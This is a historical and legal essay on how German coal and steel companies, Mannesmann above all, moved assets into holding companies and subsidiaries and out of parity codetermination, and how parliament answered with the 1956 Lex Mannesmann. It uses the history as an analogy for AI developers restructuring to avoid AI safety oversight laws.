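# Moving assets into new companies to escape governance rules: the Lex Mannesmann and AI safety oversight

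## Codetermination, company groups and the reach of a law

Codetermination (*Mitbestimmung*) is the legal right of employees to fill seats on a company's supervisory board. German law provides several forms of it, and since 1951 the strongest has applied to companies in coal, iron and steel. Because this form depends on a company's own line of business, it may not cover the parent company of a group whose coal or steel business is in a subsidiary. The steel firm Mannesmann exposed this problem in the 1950s, and the West German parliament responded in 1956 with a supplementary law nicknamed the Lex Mannesmann. Some recent AI safety laws similarly place duties on the company that trains a large AI model or offers one to the public, and AI developers can also be groups of companies that move assets among themselves.

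### Two boards and a labour director

A German stock corporation (*Aktiengesellschaft*) has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Nobody may sit on both. Under the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), in juris' translation of the statute as it stood in 2023, the supervisory board appoints managers for at most five years at a time and can dismiss one early only for grave cause, such as gross dereliction of duty. It may inspect the books but may not manage the company. Certain kinds of transaction need its consent, but if it refuses, the managers can appeal to the shareholders' general meeting, which can overrule the refusal with three quarters of the votes cast.

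Where no codetermination law applies, shareholders fill every seat on the supervisory board. Codetermination gives employees some of those seats, and so a say in who manages the company and in transactions that need the board's consent, but not in daily business.

In coal and steel companies, employees also have influence on the management board through one of its members, the labour director (*Arbeitsdirektor*), who handles personnel matters and ranks equally with the other managers. The supervisory board cannot appoint or remove a labour director against the votes of most of its employee-side members.

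### Parity, one third and near-parity

Parity means equal numbers of employee and shareholder seats, with a further neutral member who can break a tie. According to Eurofound's *Court sets stricter limits on coal, iron and steel co-determination* (1999), it began under the occupation, when the British military government and the trade unions agreed on it in 1947 and 1948 for the coal and steel companies that were to emerge from the break-up of the old combines. After the Federal Republic was founded, employers wanted to abolish the arrangement, the unions threatened a major strike, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer brokered a compromise that kept parity in coal and steel but did not extend it to other industries. The result was the *Montan-Mitbestimmungsgesetz* of 21 May 1951 (the 1951 Act), which covered 105 companies in its first year, 71 in mining and 34 in iron and steel.

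The standard board under the Act has eleven members. German History in Documents and Images' *Co-Determination Law* (1951), an English translation, lists four representatives of the shareholders and four of the employees. Each side then adds a fifth member, an outsider who may not work for the company, hold a post in a union or employers' association, or have a material economic interest in the firm.

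The eleventh member can break a deadlock, and the Act regulates this seat in more detail than any other. The other ten members propose a candidate by majority, with at least three votes from each side, and the shareholders' meeting elects that person. If this fails, a mediation committee with two members from each side proposes three candidates, and a higher regional court can rule on whether the shareholders had good reason to reject them. The shareholders may choose the eleventh member alone only if the whole procedure fails.

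Employees in most other industries got much less representation. Section 76 of the *Works Constitution Act* (German History in Documents and Images, 1952) gives them one third of the seats on a stock corporation's supervisory board. On a board of twelve, employees' members have four votes and shareholders' members have eight. The employees' members hear the managers' reports and can object, but the shareholders' members can always outvote them by voting together.

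The 1976 Act lies between these two systems. According to Gesetze im Internet's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), it applies to companies with more than 2,000 employees that the coal and steel laws do not already cover. Shareholders and employees each have six, eight or ten seats on the board, depending on the size of the workforce, but the rules for the chair favour the shareholders. If no candidate for the chair wins two thirds of the board, the shareholders' members elect the chair and the employees' members elect the vice-chair. If a vote is tied and a second vote is tied too, the chair has a casting vote, which the vice-chair never has. These companies also have a labour director, but the employee side does not have the special veto it has under the 1951 Act.

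Suppose closing a plant needs the supervisory board's consent, and every shareholder member is in favour and every employee member is against. Under the 1952 rule the closure passes on the first vote. Under the 1976 Act it passes on the second, by the chair's casting vote. Under the 1951 Act the neutral member decides, so the managers have to persuade someone whom both sides normally had to accept.

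### Which companies the 1951 Act covered

A company came under the 1951 Act if it met conditions on its business, its legal form and its size:

- *Business.* A mining company qualified if its main purpose was to extract coal, lignite or iron ore, or to process them (by coking or briquetting, for example), under the supervision of the mining authorities. For steel the test was partly a list: the Act covered iron and steel companies to the extent that the Allied High Commission's Law No. 27 of May 1950 designated them, provided they stayed in business. It also covered companies dependent on any of these, if they met the mining test themselves or mainly produced iron and steel.
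- *Legal form.* The Act reached stock corporations and limited liability companies, as well as any mining union that was a legal person in its own right. (A mining union is an old form of mining company and has nothing to do with trade unions.)
- *Size.* It had to employ more than 1,000 people as a rule. "Unitary companies", the successor firms under Law No. 27, qualified at any size.

The German text in German History in Documents and Images' *Mitbestimmungsgesetz* (1951) gives the main purpose as *überwiegender Betriebszweck*, the predominant purpose of the operation. A company's predominant purpose can change because its other businesses grow, even if no mine closes.

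The clause on dependent companies covered a steel company's steelmaking subsidiary but did not mention a company that merely owned the steel company.

### Company groups and control

Each company in a group is a separate legal person, with its own property, debts and boards. Creditors of a stock corporation can claim only against that corporation's assets. In German law, one company controls another if it can exert a controlling influence on it, directly or indirectly. According to the juris translation, the law presumes that a majority owner controls the company. Companies under the common management of a controlling company form a group. Here, an affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

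How far a parent company can give its subsidiary orders depends on whether the two have signed a control contract. The Stock Corporation Act's chapter *Types of inter-company agreements* defines this as a contract by which a company lets another enterprise direct its management. Under such a contract, the parent may give binding directions to the subsidiary's management board. The chapter *Power of direction as well as liability and responsibilities* allows even directions that harm the subsidiary if they serve the parent or the group, unless the contract rules that out. Without a contract, the parent still has its votes and influence, but *Liability and responsibilities in the case of no control agreement existing* bars it from using them to the subsidiary's disadvantage unless it compensates the subsidiary for the loss.

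These provisions date from 1965, but groups were already signing comparable contracts in the early 1950s, mainly for tax reasons. Potthoff (1955), in *Der Angriff gegen die Montan-Mitbestimmung*, an article in a trade-union journal, described contracts under which the subsidiary handed its profits to the parent, the parent covered the subsidiary's losses, and the authorities taxed only the parent.

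Consider a hypothetical group of three companies. The parent, Holding, has 60 office staff and no business except owning shares. It owns all the shares in Steelworks, which has 8,000 employees, and Machine Works, which has 5,000, and it has a control contract with Steelworks. The 1951 Act covers Steelworks, which has a parity board and a labour director. Machine Works produces neither coal nor steel, so its employees get one third of the board seats. Holding meets neither the business nor the size condition of the 1951 Act, and its own board follows the one-third rule.

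But Holding's managers cast every vote at Steelworks' general meeting, choose the shareholder representatives on its supervisory board and can order Steelworks' managers to shut down a furnace. Steelworks' employees keep all their seats on the board, but Holding now makes the company's large decisions.

Some on the owners' side agreed. Potthoff quoted the chairman of the supervisory board of Klöckner-Werke, another steel group, who told shareholders in October 1953 that a holding company without codetermination would in practice have cancelled codetermination in its subsidiaries, because it had the right to instruct them. Potthoff was arguing the unions' case and picked the quotation to suit it, but the chairman had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Potthoff also pointed out that the dispute would never have arisen if the groups had run their mines and steelworks as departments of a single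 company, as Mannesmann, Hoesch and Klöckner had done until 1945. The same steelworks, under the same owners, would then have brought the whole company under the Act.

### Four kinds of rule

Lawmakers have several tools for deciding who a legal duty applies to. One is the *coverage trigger*, the fact that brings a business under the law. If a town requires every café with more than 40 seats to have a second fire exit, the trigger is the number of seats. The trigger in the 1951 Act combined main business, legal form and headcount. Other laws use revenue or computing power.

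The owner of a 50-seat café might try to escape a rule for larger cafés by putting up a wall and registering two 25-seat cafés under separate companies. An *attribution rule* prevents this by counting one company's activity, revenue or staff as another's. The town would add up the seats of all the cafés one owner has in the building. Section 5 of the 1976 Act, in the Gesetze im Internet text, is a broad attribution rule. It counts the employees of every company in the group as employees of the parent, so a parent with 100 staff and a subsidiary with 2,500 counts as having 2,600 and must give employees half the seats on its board. If the head of the group has a legal form outside the Act, the duty falls on the nearest company below it whose form the Act covers.

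The equivalent rule in the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004), which succeeded the one-third rule of 1952, is narrower. The Act applies to companies with more than 500 employees, but a subsidiary's staff count towards the parent's total only if the two companies have a control contract or the parent has formally integrated the subsidiary. A newly founded parent with 100 staff and a subsidiary with 900 must therefore give its employees a third of the supervisory board seats if it signs such a contract, but none if it relies on its shareholding alone. An attribution rule can also be based on business activity instead of staff numbers. In its later form, which ZAAR reproduces, the 1956 Act binds a parent whose coal and steel subsidiaries earn at least a fifth of the group's turnover, after subtracting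 the cost of bought-in materials and services.

A *continuation rule* keeps a business bound for a time after it stops meeting the trigger. For example, a café that cuts its seats from 50 to 35 might have to keep its second exit open for another three years. Under the continuation rule in the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951), as amended up to 2015, parity ends only when a company has missed one of the conditions for six financial years in a row. The original Act had no such period.

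With a *purpose test*, the authorities disregard a transaction whose aim was to avoid the law. The inspector treats the two cafés as one if the owner built the wall to escape the fire-exit rule, but not if the owner built it because a tenant wanted half the room. This is the only one of the four tools that requires anyone to find out why something was done. The coverage rules of the 1951 and 1976 Acts depend on employees, business activity and years, not on motive.

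### Avoidance, evasion and ordinary reorganisation

A café owner who removes ten seats to get below the limit is avoiding the rule, which is lawful unless a purpose test or similar provision applies. An owner who keeps the seats in a back room and reports 40 is evading it, which is unlawful under any of these rules because the duty never ended. An owner who removes ten seats to make room for a bigger kitchen has reorganised for other reasons and loses the duty as a side effect. Under a bare coverage trigger, this owner and the avoider are in the same position.

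Company cases are harder to sort because one decision can have several motives. A 1980 Bundestag bill described the problem without reference to motive: decisions under company law can create the conditions for a firm to drop out of coal and steel codetermination. Observers have disagreed about how much was deliberate. Potthoff wrote of an attack on codetermination. In the Eurofound article, Stefan Zagelmeyer of the employer-funded German Economic Institute attributed the decline of parity in parent companies mainly to their move out of steel into other industries. Both may be right, since Potthoff was describing the early 1950s and Zagelmeyer mostly the decades after 1960.

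### Terms from AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Its developer trains it by running large amounts of data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training; California's law, for instance, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether in a public app, as a paid service for other businesses or inside the developer's own offices. Laws on safety reporting typically require a developer to publish how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them, to release a summary of the results with each new model, and to notify a public authority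 of serious incidents. One company can do all of this, or a group can divide the work so that one affiliate trains the model, another holds the weights, another owns the data centre and another sells access to customers.

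## Mannesmann's holding company and the 1956 Act

Mannesmann's holding company came out of the Allied break-up of the steel industry. The unions accepted it, and its first supervisory board had parity. A group of shareholders first tried to use the gap in the 1951 Act in 1953, and by then the government had already drafted a law to close it. This evidence from the 1950s suggests a slower and less deliberate process than the one in short accounts of the case, which often say that the firm set up the holding company to escape parity.

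### How the holding company came about

Until 1945 Mannesmann's mines and steelworks were departments of a single company, Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG. The Allies then split up the large coal and steel groups. According to Potthoff's *Montanindustrie in der Retorte* (1955), four steelworks left their groups and became independent stock corporations on 1 March 1947, and another twenty had followed by April 1948.

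The trustees in charge of the steel industry soon began rejoining these companies, because they wanted firms that could compete on the world market. They also had to secure supplies of coal and coke. In Potthoff's account of the negotiations, leading figures in mining thought supply contracts would be enough, while the old groups wanted steelworks and mines to have common owners again. The Allies opposed common ownership. The federal government eventually joined the talks, which led to a compromise proposal in March 1951.

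Under the plan, coal and steel could have a common owner as long as the mines were in a legally separate company. A parent company could hold all the shares in both a mining company and a steel company. Or a mining company and a steel company could each own half of a third company, which would dig coal for the steelworks. The mining side preferred the common parent. The mining and steel companies would then rank side by side as sister companies, and further agreements would give the mining side influence over the parent.

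The German Trade Union Federation (DGB) and the mining and metalworking unions consented only on the understanding that codetermination would also apply in the new parent companies.

The parent company was a way to reunite coal and steel that the Allies would tolerate and the mining side would accept. Nobody seems to have chosen this structure to weaken the employees' position, so a purpose test would have raised few objections in 1951. The structure still weakened their position because of the gap in the 1951 Act.

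### The amendment of April 1951

The Bundestag knew about this gap before it passed the Act. In the final debate on 10 April, recorded in Deutscher Bundestag's *132. Sitzung* (1951), the Social Democrats (SPD) proposed extending the list of covered companies to include those whose main business was holding shares in the coal and steel companies already on it. The Bundestag had rejected a similar amendment at the previous reading. The new wording came from the DGB, which had sent it to the parliamentary parties four days earlier.

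Koch, speaking for the SPD, argued that parliament should write laws generally enough to cover situations that might arise later, and that holding companies were a real possibility wherever coal and steel were to be combined. He also read out a warning from the DGB that it would reconsider its support for such combinations if the Bundestag refused. Euler, of the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), replied that the unions were evidently ready to change their economic judgment to win a political demand.

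Schröder, of the Christian Democrats (CDU), gave the main reply, with two reasons for waiting. First, the CDU did not want to encourage the founding of holding companies, though it accepted that one might occasionally be useful. Second, if one were founded, parliament would have to decide the size of its supervisory board and who should sit on its management board, which a single general clause could not do well. He added that the CDU would not refuse to make suitable rules once the need became acute. The Bundestag rejected the amendment on a show of hands.

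In *Die Regelung der Mitbestimmung in den Holdinggesellschaften der Montanindustrie* (1955), Sabel, a CDU deputy who had chaired the Bundestag's working group on codetermination, recalled that the occupying powers had voiced concerns about holding companies and that the German side was not yet sure it needed them. By his account, everyone understood that the position would change at once if such companies were formed.

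The amendment might not have worked as drafted. It added holding companies to the list of businesses but kept the size condition, and a holding company with a small head office does not employ 1,000 people. Such a company would have come under the Act only if it counted as a "unitary company", which qualified at any size. Schöne (1951) reported in *Das parlamentarische Werden des Mitbestimmungs-Gesetzes* that the government's original bill covered companies with more than 1,000 employees or nominal capital of more than one million marks. A holding company can easily meet a capital test with a handful of staff, but the Bundestag had removed that alternative to keep small firms out of the Act.

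### Parity by contract

By the end of 1951, Mannesmann had firm plans for a new company, Mannesmann AG, to own the coal and steel companies, which would remain separate stock corporations. Mannesmann was the first of the new groups to settle its structure and could not wait for parliament to act.

The DGB therefore made a contract with the supervisory board of the old Mannesmannröhren-Werke, which acted for the shareholders. According to the preamble, which Potthoff quotes, they made it because the authorities intended to adapt the law for the parent company, but this would take time, and the parent had to be formed quickly for economic reasons. The contract was to lapse when a new statute or an industry-wide agreement replaced it. Until then, Mannesmann AG would fill its supervisory board as the 1951 Act prescribed and add a management board member to deal mainly with social and personnel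 matters.

The contract also addressed what contemporaries called *Potenzierung*, the multiplication of codetermination. On the eleven-member board of a steel subsidiary, the employee side held five seats and the parent, as owner, chose the five shareholder members. If employees also held half the seats on the parent's board, they had a say in choosing those five and could end up with more than parity in the subsidiary. The problem was greater in Mannesmann's processing works, where the law gave employees only a third of the seats. The contract therefore allowed the parent to appoint shareholder members in its subsidiaries only if the shareholder members of its own board agreed.

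Ohashi (大橋), in *マンネスマン社における経営参加をめぐる紛争* (1986), a Japanese study of the codetermination disputes at Mannesmann, says that the occupying powers permitted Mannesmann AG only on condition that its supervisory board followed the 1951 Act, which required parity. This fits with Potthoff's version, since the contract may have been how the parties met the condition. The company started in 1952 with parity and with no factories of its own. According to Ohashi, it controlled about twenty subsidiaries and had taken over most of the old company's assets. The rest went to two other successors, the mining company Consolidation Bergbau AG and the steel and engineering company Stahlindustrie und Maschinenbau AG.

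### The bill that stalled

Meanwhile the labour side expected a statute. Late in 1951 the government drafted a supplement extending the 1951 Act to parent companies, and the draft went to the cabinet in January 1952. According to its explanatory notes, which Potthoff quotes at length, the Bundestag had deliberately left the question of parent companies open because nobody knew whether any would be formed. The notes add that such companies had now become necessary and that the law needed a supplement.

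On 16 January the newspapers reported that the cabinet had not approved the bill, because some ministers wanted to discuss it further. It later emerged that the main opponent was Thomas Dehler, the FDP justice minister. No new bill reached the Bundestag until late 1954.

In the meantime parliament passed the Works Constitution Act of 1952, with its one-third rule. The central legal question became whether this law also applied to the coal and steel holding companies. Those who said it did relied on the text of the 1951 Act. They argued that the general law applied because holding companies were not among the companies the 1951 Act defined as covered. Sabel and Potthoff disagreed, basing their arguments on what lawmakers and companies had intended. Sabel wrote that nobody had ever seriously claimed that the 1952 law was the statute anticipated in the contracts. Potthoff cited a July 1952 newspaper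 article that called it an error to think the new law had settled the matter.

The companies' conduct supports them on intention. Eight groups signed agreements like Mannesmann's, and four did so after the Bundestag had passed the 1952 law: Gelsenkirchener Bergwerks AG, Ilseder Hütte, the Rheinhausen mining and steel company and the Reichswerke. These companies would have had little reason to promise more than the law required if they thought it had just given them a less demanding option, unless they wanted peace with the unions, which was probably also a motive. The chairman of Klöckner-Werke's supervisory board told shareholders that the managers had to be realistic, because they could not expect the unions to give up codetermination.

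But a voluntary agreement is weaker than a statute when someone who did not negotiate it objects. The contract at Mannesmann depended on the shareholders' meeting, which elected the board.

### The shareholders' meeting and the Düsseldorf judgment

On 26 June 1953 Mannesmann AG's shareholders met with their full rights under company law for the first time since the Allied seizure. The management had already negotiated a compromise on the board elections in line with the contract. The *Wertpapier-Schutzvereinigung*, an association for protecting small investors, opposed the compromise. The association represented a minority even of the small shareholders, according to Potthoff, while the banks voted most of the shares on behalf of customers who had deposited them.

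Potthoff writes that the compromise "was not accepted", but also describes a two-part election. The meeting elected ten members for a board of fifteen. Two of the ten were DGB nominees, and a third was the neutral member who had previously held the fifteenth seat. The meeting also elected five more employee-side members, on condition that the 1951 Act applied to the parent company. Most likely, the meeting adopted this conditional arrangement and the investors' association refused to accept it. The association lodged an objection and then sued.

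In its press statement after the meeting, the association presented the case as a matter of principle, asking whether shareholders would voluntarily share the economic direction of their companies with employees on equal terms, or whether private property should keep the dominant role that the 1952 law gave it. It compared the 1951 Act to a bulge in the front line that it was trying to straighten.

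The Düsseldorf regional court dismissed the suit on 21 December 1953, but said in its reasons that parent companies came under the 1952 law and not the 1951 Act. The association had wanted this statement, so it did not appeal. Potthoff does not explain why the suit failed if the association was right about the law. It may have failed because the election was conditional. If the 1951 Act did not apply, the five extra members never took their seats, and the court had nothing to annul.

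Because nobody appealed, no higher court ruled on the question. Other groups had reached similar compromises at their own shareholders' meetings, and nobody challenged those. One of the eight agreements, at the Reichswerke, dates from February 1954, two months after the judgment. The decision still mattered a great deal politically. Sabel wrote that it devalued the private agreements and so made legislation urgent.

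This left Mannesmann's board incomplete. The management asked the workforce to elect representatives under the 1952 law. The employees' side refused and, on 10 February 1954, asked the labour court to declare that no such election should take place. In May the court held that it had no jurisdiction. The employees appealed, but the appeal court suspended the case because parliament had taken up the matter.

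The commercial register court eventually completed the board by emergency appointment. Mannesmann's articles required at least eleven members, and the 1952 law required a number divisible by three, so the court concluded that the board needed twelve. The shareholders had elected ten people unconditionally, including two DGB nominees. The court added a manual worker and a salaried employee, both members of the works council of Mannesmann AG. This gave the employee side four of the twelve seats, the one third that the weaker 1952 law prescribed.

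### Who wanted the weaker rules

In Ohashi's account, by contrast, once the 1952 law was in place the company itself claimed that it applied to Mannesmann. The Düsseldorf court agreed, and Mannesmann then changed its board to one employee member for every two shareholder members and abolished the post of labour director.

Potthoff's account of who started the dispute is better supported. The management had negotiated the compromise that the investors' association attacked. Mannesmann AG was presumably the defendant, since a suit against a decision of the shareholders' meeting is normally a suit against the company. It would be odd for shareholders to have to sue their own company over the weaker law if the company had pressed for that law itself.

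Ohashi and Potthoff also used different sources. Ohashi covers the 1950s in a few paragraphs, as background to a later dispute, and relies mainly on a 1982 book by Spieker and Strohauer, who had been employee representatives on Mannesmann's supervisory board. Potthoff was not neutral either, but wrote within two years of the judgment and quoted the company's annual report on how the board was completed. After the judgment, however, the management adopted the court's view and called for elections under the 1952 law. Ohashi may have treated some shareholders' resistance and the management's later acceptance as a single stage.

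The accounts agree about the ratio on the board, although Ohashi leaves out the emergency appointment. They conflict on the labour director, a post that Ohashi says Mannesmann abolished. Potthoff reports that in the spring of 1955 the management board still had a member who acted as labour director, with reduced responsibilities. Ohashi may be referring to the post's legal status, or may be wrong.

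### What was at stake in the parent company

Mannesmann's coal and steel subsidiaries kept their parity boards throughout. The unions fought over the parent because it could direct those subsidiaries. The government's draft of January 1952 had given the same reason for extending codetermination to parent companies, and Sabel wrote that both bills that later came before the Bundestag were based on this reasoning.

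In early 1955, while parliament was still working on the new law, Mannesmann's court-completed board enlarged the management from three members to nine, appointed a chair and a deputy chair, and confined the labour director's duties to the businesses under the 1951 Act. The employee side held only four of the board's twelve seats, so the shareholder members could make these changes even against its united opposition. Under parity, they would have needed the neutral member's vote to do so.

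The editors' introduction to Pahl's *Zusammenfassung wichtiger Aspekte des Gesetzes zur Mitbestimmung in der Montanindustrie* (1951) attributes the weakening of the coal and steel model partly to the decline of coal and partly to the rise of holding companies, which moved the important decisions about the individual companies up to the parent.

The employers' associations opposed any extension on principle. They argued that responsibility for running a company was indivisible and that shared control would break it up. They also held that capital and labour should be independent partners, and that parity on the employers' own board would undermine this. The unions answered that parity left the managers' responsibility intact and had not damaged collective bargaining. They could also point out that nobody had tried to prove the 1951 Act a failure, although it had been in force for several years.

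The coal and steel owners were less united than these arguments suggest. Potthoff observed that most of the opposition came from employers in other industries, who hoped to bring down the 1951 Act as well. Sabel also found that employers were divided. But in January 1955 Hermann Reusch openly attacked the 1951 Act, telling the shareholders of the steel group Gutehoffnungshütte that it was the product of "brutal blackmail" by the unions. Workers at the Oberhausen steelworks struck for a day, and the rest of the coal and steel industry followed.

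### Two bills in the Bundestag

Sabel had drafted a bill at the request of the CDU's social committees, and a group of CDU deputies introduced it in late 1954 because the government's own bill was taking too long. The government then produced its bill. Both bills extended codetermination to parent companies, but they differed on when a parent should count as a coal and steel company and on how much codetermination its employees should have.

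These groups also owned pipe mills, machine factories and other processing works. If the 1951 rules had covered every parent with a coal mine, a large engineering group with one small mine would have had a parity board. Both bills therefore covered a parent only if coal and steel predominated in the group.

The government proposed to measure this by turnover, after deducting the cost of raw and auxiliary materials. Without the deduction, steel sold to a pipe mill in the same group would be counted twice, the second time as part of the pipe mill's sales. The deduction can decide the result. Suppose a steel subsidiary sells goods for 100 million marks and spends 40 million on materials, while the pipe mill sells goods for 120 million and spends 75 million, mostly on steel. Steel accounts for 45 per cent of their combined turnover before the deduction (100 out of 220 million) and 57 per cent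 after it (60 out of 105 million).

Critics of this method thought it too complicated and too easy to use for disguising the facts, and Sabel reported their view with some sympathy. Someone has to decide what counts as a raw material, and the group itself supplies the figures. Counting employees would have been simpler, but opponents objected that a headcount would not show the real weight of each business. The test in Sabel's own bill was only whether companies under the 1951 Act predominantly determined the group's production, and Sabel admitted that the bill set out no way to measure this.

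The following table sets the two bills, as Sabel describes them, beside the law that parliament passed in 1956, as Ohashi describes it.

| | Government bill | CDU deputies' bill | 1956 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the parent is covered | Coal and steel predominate in the group's turnover, less materials | Companies under the 1951 Act predominantly determine the group's production | Coal and steel subsidiaries account for half of the group's turnover |
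| Labour director in the parent | None | Yes, if coal and steel make up at least 75 per cent | Yes, but without the employee side's special veto |
| Employee side of the board | Three members elected by the staff and two sent by the unions, on a board of eleven | The same, and also in companies directly under the 1951 Act | Parity, with fewer union members than staff members |

The dispute over the labour director was about the purpose of the job. The government reasoned that a holding company has few employees, so a personnel manager there would have little to do. Sabel replied that the parent's management board made decisions for the subsidiaries, and that employees needed somebody they trusted on that board. Almost all the existing holding companies had already conceded such a post.

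Sabel presented the law as a way to keep codetermination at its existing level, with small deviations in both directions. Employees of the processing works would gain some influence through the parent's board in groups where coal and steel predominated. Where processing predominated, coal and steel workers would keep parity in their own company but have none on the parent's board. The DGB told the Bundestag's committees in March 1955 that both bills fell short of the 1951 Act and of the contracts, and would make codetermination in the subsidiaries practically ineffective.

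### The Act of 7 August 1956

The Bundestag adopted elements of both bills in the supplementary law of 7 August 1956. As amended, the *Gesetz zur Ergänzung des Gesetzes über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer* (juris, 1956) applies to stock corporations and limited liability companies that control a company whose employees have codetermination under the 1951 Act. A parent that controlled a steelworks came under the 1956 Act only if its coal and steel subsidiaries also characterised the group, which at first meant accounting for half of the group's turnover. Parliament later lowered the figure to one fifth.

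Because this attribution rule depended on what the subsidiaries produced, merely putting a new company on top of a steel group could no longer remove parity at the top, whatever the reason for the reorganisation. But the Act did not preserve parity in groups where steel had become a smaller part of the business, which could happen through buying engineering firms as well as closing furnaces.

The Act also gave employees weaker rights in the parent company than the 1951 Act gave them in a steel company. Both laws require equal numbers of employee and shareholder representatives on the supervisory board, but Ohashi names two differences between them.

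The 1956 Act gave the unions fewer employee seats than the staff, whereas under the 1951 Act each had filled the same number, two on the standard board. Supporters of the change could say that it was more democratic. Sabel had defended the same change in the CDU bill by arguing that a direct vote would interest the whole workforce in the board. One argument against it is that union officials, unlike the staff, do not depend on the company for their jobs.

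Employees also lost their veto over the labour director. Under the 1956 Act, the shareholder members and the neutral member could together appoint a parent company's labour director even if every employee member voted against the appointment. Ohashi notes that these provisions anticipated parts of the 1976 Act.

The Act became known as the Lex Mannesmann after the company whose dispute had made it urgent, though neither Sabel nor Potthoff used the name when they discussed the bills in 1955. The name reflects what finally moved parliament to act, but it makes the law sound like a response to one company's manoeuvre. The government had drafted a supplement more than a year before the shareholders' meeting of June 1953, and eight groups had needed one.

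### Mannesmann under the new law

Mannesmann at first denied that the law named after it applied to the company, arguing that its coal and steel subsidiaries did not account for half of the group's turnover. Ohashi gives no figures, so the claim is hard to judge, but it was at least plausible for a group with large processing businesses. Critics of the turnover test had expected this kind of argument. About a year later, in 1957, Mannesmann accepted the Act.

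In 1955 the group brought in the other two successor companies, restoring most of the pre-war Mannesmann. In 1958 and 1959 the parent, Mannesmann AG, absorbed many of its subsidiaries by merger, including coal and steel companies, and turned them into departments. Because it now operated mines and steelworks itself, it came directly under the 1951 Act from the spring of 1959. That Act required the stronger union representation and protected labour director that the 1956 Act did not require in parent companies.

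This is hard to reconcile with the view that Mannesmann arranged its structure mainly to avoid parity. Ohashi describes a long-standing hostility to the 1951 Act within the company, and the disputes of 1953 and 1956 lend that some support. But the company carried out mergers that put it under the stricter law, when it could have kept its subsidiaries separate and stayed under the milder one. Ohashi does not say why. The mergers restored the group's pre-1945 structure, and the managers may have thought the advantages of a single company outweighed the drawbacks of stronger codetermination.

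Employees now had full parity at the top of the group because the parent company ran the mines and steelworks itself. Moving those operations back into a subsidiary would put the parent's status in question again.

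## The 1980 plan to lease out the steelworks

In June 1980 Mannesmann AG's management announced a plan to lease the parent company's steelworks to a subsidiary, Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG. The group would keep the furnaces and make the same steel, but the parent would stop producing steel and so fall outside the 1951 Act. The difficulty in the 1950s had been a new company placed above the steelworks in the corporate structure, whereas now a company already under the Act would pass its steel business to an affiliate, much as an AI developer might move a model to a sister company.

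### A parent company with one steel department

Mannesmann had been moving out of coal and steel for years. According to Ohashi, its mines went to Ruhrkohle AG, a company founded in 1969, and its tube mills to Mannesmannröhren-Werke in 1970. Thyssen, another steel group, owned a quarter of the tube company. Mannesmann also bought engineering firms, including the hydraulics maker Rexroth and the machinery maker Demag.

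The steelworks stayed in the parent company as a department, and by 1980 they made only semi-finished steel for the tube mills. The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers' role in sharing management decisions faces a fresh test*, from October 1980, puts their workforce at about 10,000 of the group's 106,000 employees. Because the parent had this department, it remained under the 1951 Act and had a supervisory board of ten shareholder members, ten employee members and a neutral member.

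Under a lease of this kind, the tenant runs the plant in its own name and for its own profit, and pays the owner rent. The tube company would remain under the 1951 Act, but the parent would come under the 1976 Act, which favours the shareholders in a tie. The 1956 Act would not apply to the parent, because steel and pipe made up only about 40 per cent of the group's turnover and the Act required half.

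### Savings or escape

The managers presented the lease as a way to rescue the tube business. The Christian Science Monitor's *Steel strike threatens West German labor harmony*, from August 1980, describes the pressure from cheaper Japanese and South Korean steel. The tube division had lost 47 million marks the previous year. The company expected that putting steelmaking and tube-making under one management would make its products easier to sell and save about 50 million marks a year in overheads. The plan would eliminate 800 jobs without dismissals.

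The company could also argue that more employees would have a vote, since the 1976 Act would include employees of all the group's German companies. Under the 1951 Act, the staff of the engineering subsidiaries had no part in choosing the parent's board. Their exclusion was a real defect in the older law, and the SPD soon proposed to correct it without giving up parity.

The metalworkers' union, IG Metall, replied that the real aim was to escape the 1951 Act, and the way the plan emerged added to its suspicion. On 30 April the supervisory board discussed the steelworks' poor results and the need to cut overheads, but nobody mentioned codetermination. Eugen Loderer, the chair of IG Metall and deputy chair of the board, learned of the consequences for codetermination on 28 May, a week after the subsidiaries concerned did. In the union's press statements of 3 July, which *Der Kampf um die Montan-Mitbestimmung*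 reprints, Loderer compared the plan to a "Nacht-und-Nebel-Aktion", a cloak-and-dagger operation.

Spieker and Strohauer, the employee representatives whose book Ohashi relies on, later called the savings estimate vague and said it was meant to hide the only real aim, getting rid of parity. They were parties to the dispute, but Ohashi also notes that Egon Overbeck, who had led the management board since 1962, was both the driving force behind diversification and a fierce opponent of the 1951 Act. Overbeck may well have wanted both the savings and an escape from the Act. The negotiations are better evidence of how much each mattered, because IG Metall looked for ways to achieve the savings while keeping the parent under the Act.

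### The union's three counter-proposals

IG Metall made two proposals on 7 July. One was to leave the steelworks and the tube company where they were and put the same people in charge of both. The 1951 Act would then still cover both. Mannesmann replied that this would not integrate the two businesses closely enough.

The other proposal reversed the lease. The tube company would lease its mills and transfer its employees to the parent, and a new operating company would combine steel and tubes. The 1951 Act would cover both the parent and the operating company. Mannesmann objected that this would put more steel into the parent after years of effort to move steel out of it. It also doubted that Thyssen would agree.

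On 30 July the union suggested an operating contract (*Betriebsführungsvertrag*). Under this contract, the tube company would run the steelworks in its own name, but the parent would take the profits and losses. The steelworkers would remain the parent's employees, although the tube company would direct their work. The 1951 Act would still apply to the parent because it would keep both the business and its staff.

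Mannesmann took this proposal more seriously. It complained that managers would have to act sometimes for the tube company and sometimes for the parent, that steelworkers would be in a similar position, and that the arrangement could lead to quarrels with Thyssen over profits. It also estimated that the arrangement would save about 15 million marks a year less than the lease. On 11 August it still offered to use an operating contract from January to June 1981 and switch to the lease on 1 July, which would give the newly elected Bundestag time to address the matter. IG Metall wanted the contract to last at least until parliament passed a law to protect parity. Neither side gave way, and the talks collapsed on 27 August.

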